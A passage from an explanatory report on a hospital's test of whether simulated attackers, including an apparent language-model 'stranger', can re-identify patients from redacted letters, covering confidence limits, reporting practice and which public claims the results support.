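Each lower limit holds with 95% confidence on its own. The hospital would have to lower the limits slightly to claim with the same confidence that they all hold at once.

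The controls show that the stranger was competent but far from perfect, since it missed six volunteers whose traces were on the web. Leaving out the six refusals would raise its success rate only to 4.1%. Duong and colleagues recommend reporting every attacker, including any that reverses a result, and the smallest difference between redaction methods that the test could have detected. That difference matters for the hospital's second test, because if the stranger named five of 300 patients after the stricter redaction, the fall from 12 could still be chance.

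The acquaintance's results are the main reason for choosing an institute in another region. Broader terms may stop the stranger, but probably not someone who knows the patient. The hospital should also ask the researchers whether the new versions are useful to them. Palisson suggests giving recipients an anonymised sample and adjusting the redaction to their needs, within the risk limit.

The public version of the report must leave out the names, the search queries and the clues. Mentioning that the most exposed patient was an organ builder would identify Farrow to many people in Ardmouth.

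The expiry date applies to the stranger's 288 failures, not its 12 successes. BLG reports that the IPC considers two or three years a typical interval between risk assessments. That is too long for language-model attacks, which improved sharply within 15 months in Wen and Li's tests.

### What the hospital may claim

The hospital's press office will want a sentence or two about the test. Each claim on the left follows from the evidence, but the one beside it does not. The last pair assumes that the stranger names nobody in the second test.

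| Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|
| "With 95% confidence, an attacker can name at least 2.3% of the 2,000 patients." | "Only 4% of the patients can be identified." |
| "In November 2026, our simulated stranger failed to name 288 of 300 patients." | "The other 288 letters are anonymous." |
| "With 95% confidence, this attacker would name fewer than 1% of the patients after the stricter redaction." | "The risk of re-identification is now below 1%." |

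The word "only" in the first pair turns a minimum into a maximum. In the second pair, the hospital would rely on the stranger's failure even though the acquaintance found more than half of the letters, probably including many of the 288. In the third pair, if the hospital left out the words "this attacker", it would be promising Farrow that nobody who has a better model, or who remembers older accidents in Ardmouth, will ever read his letter.
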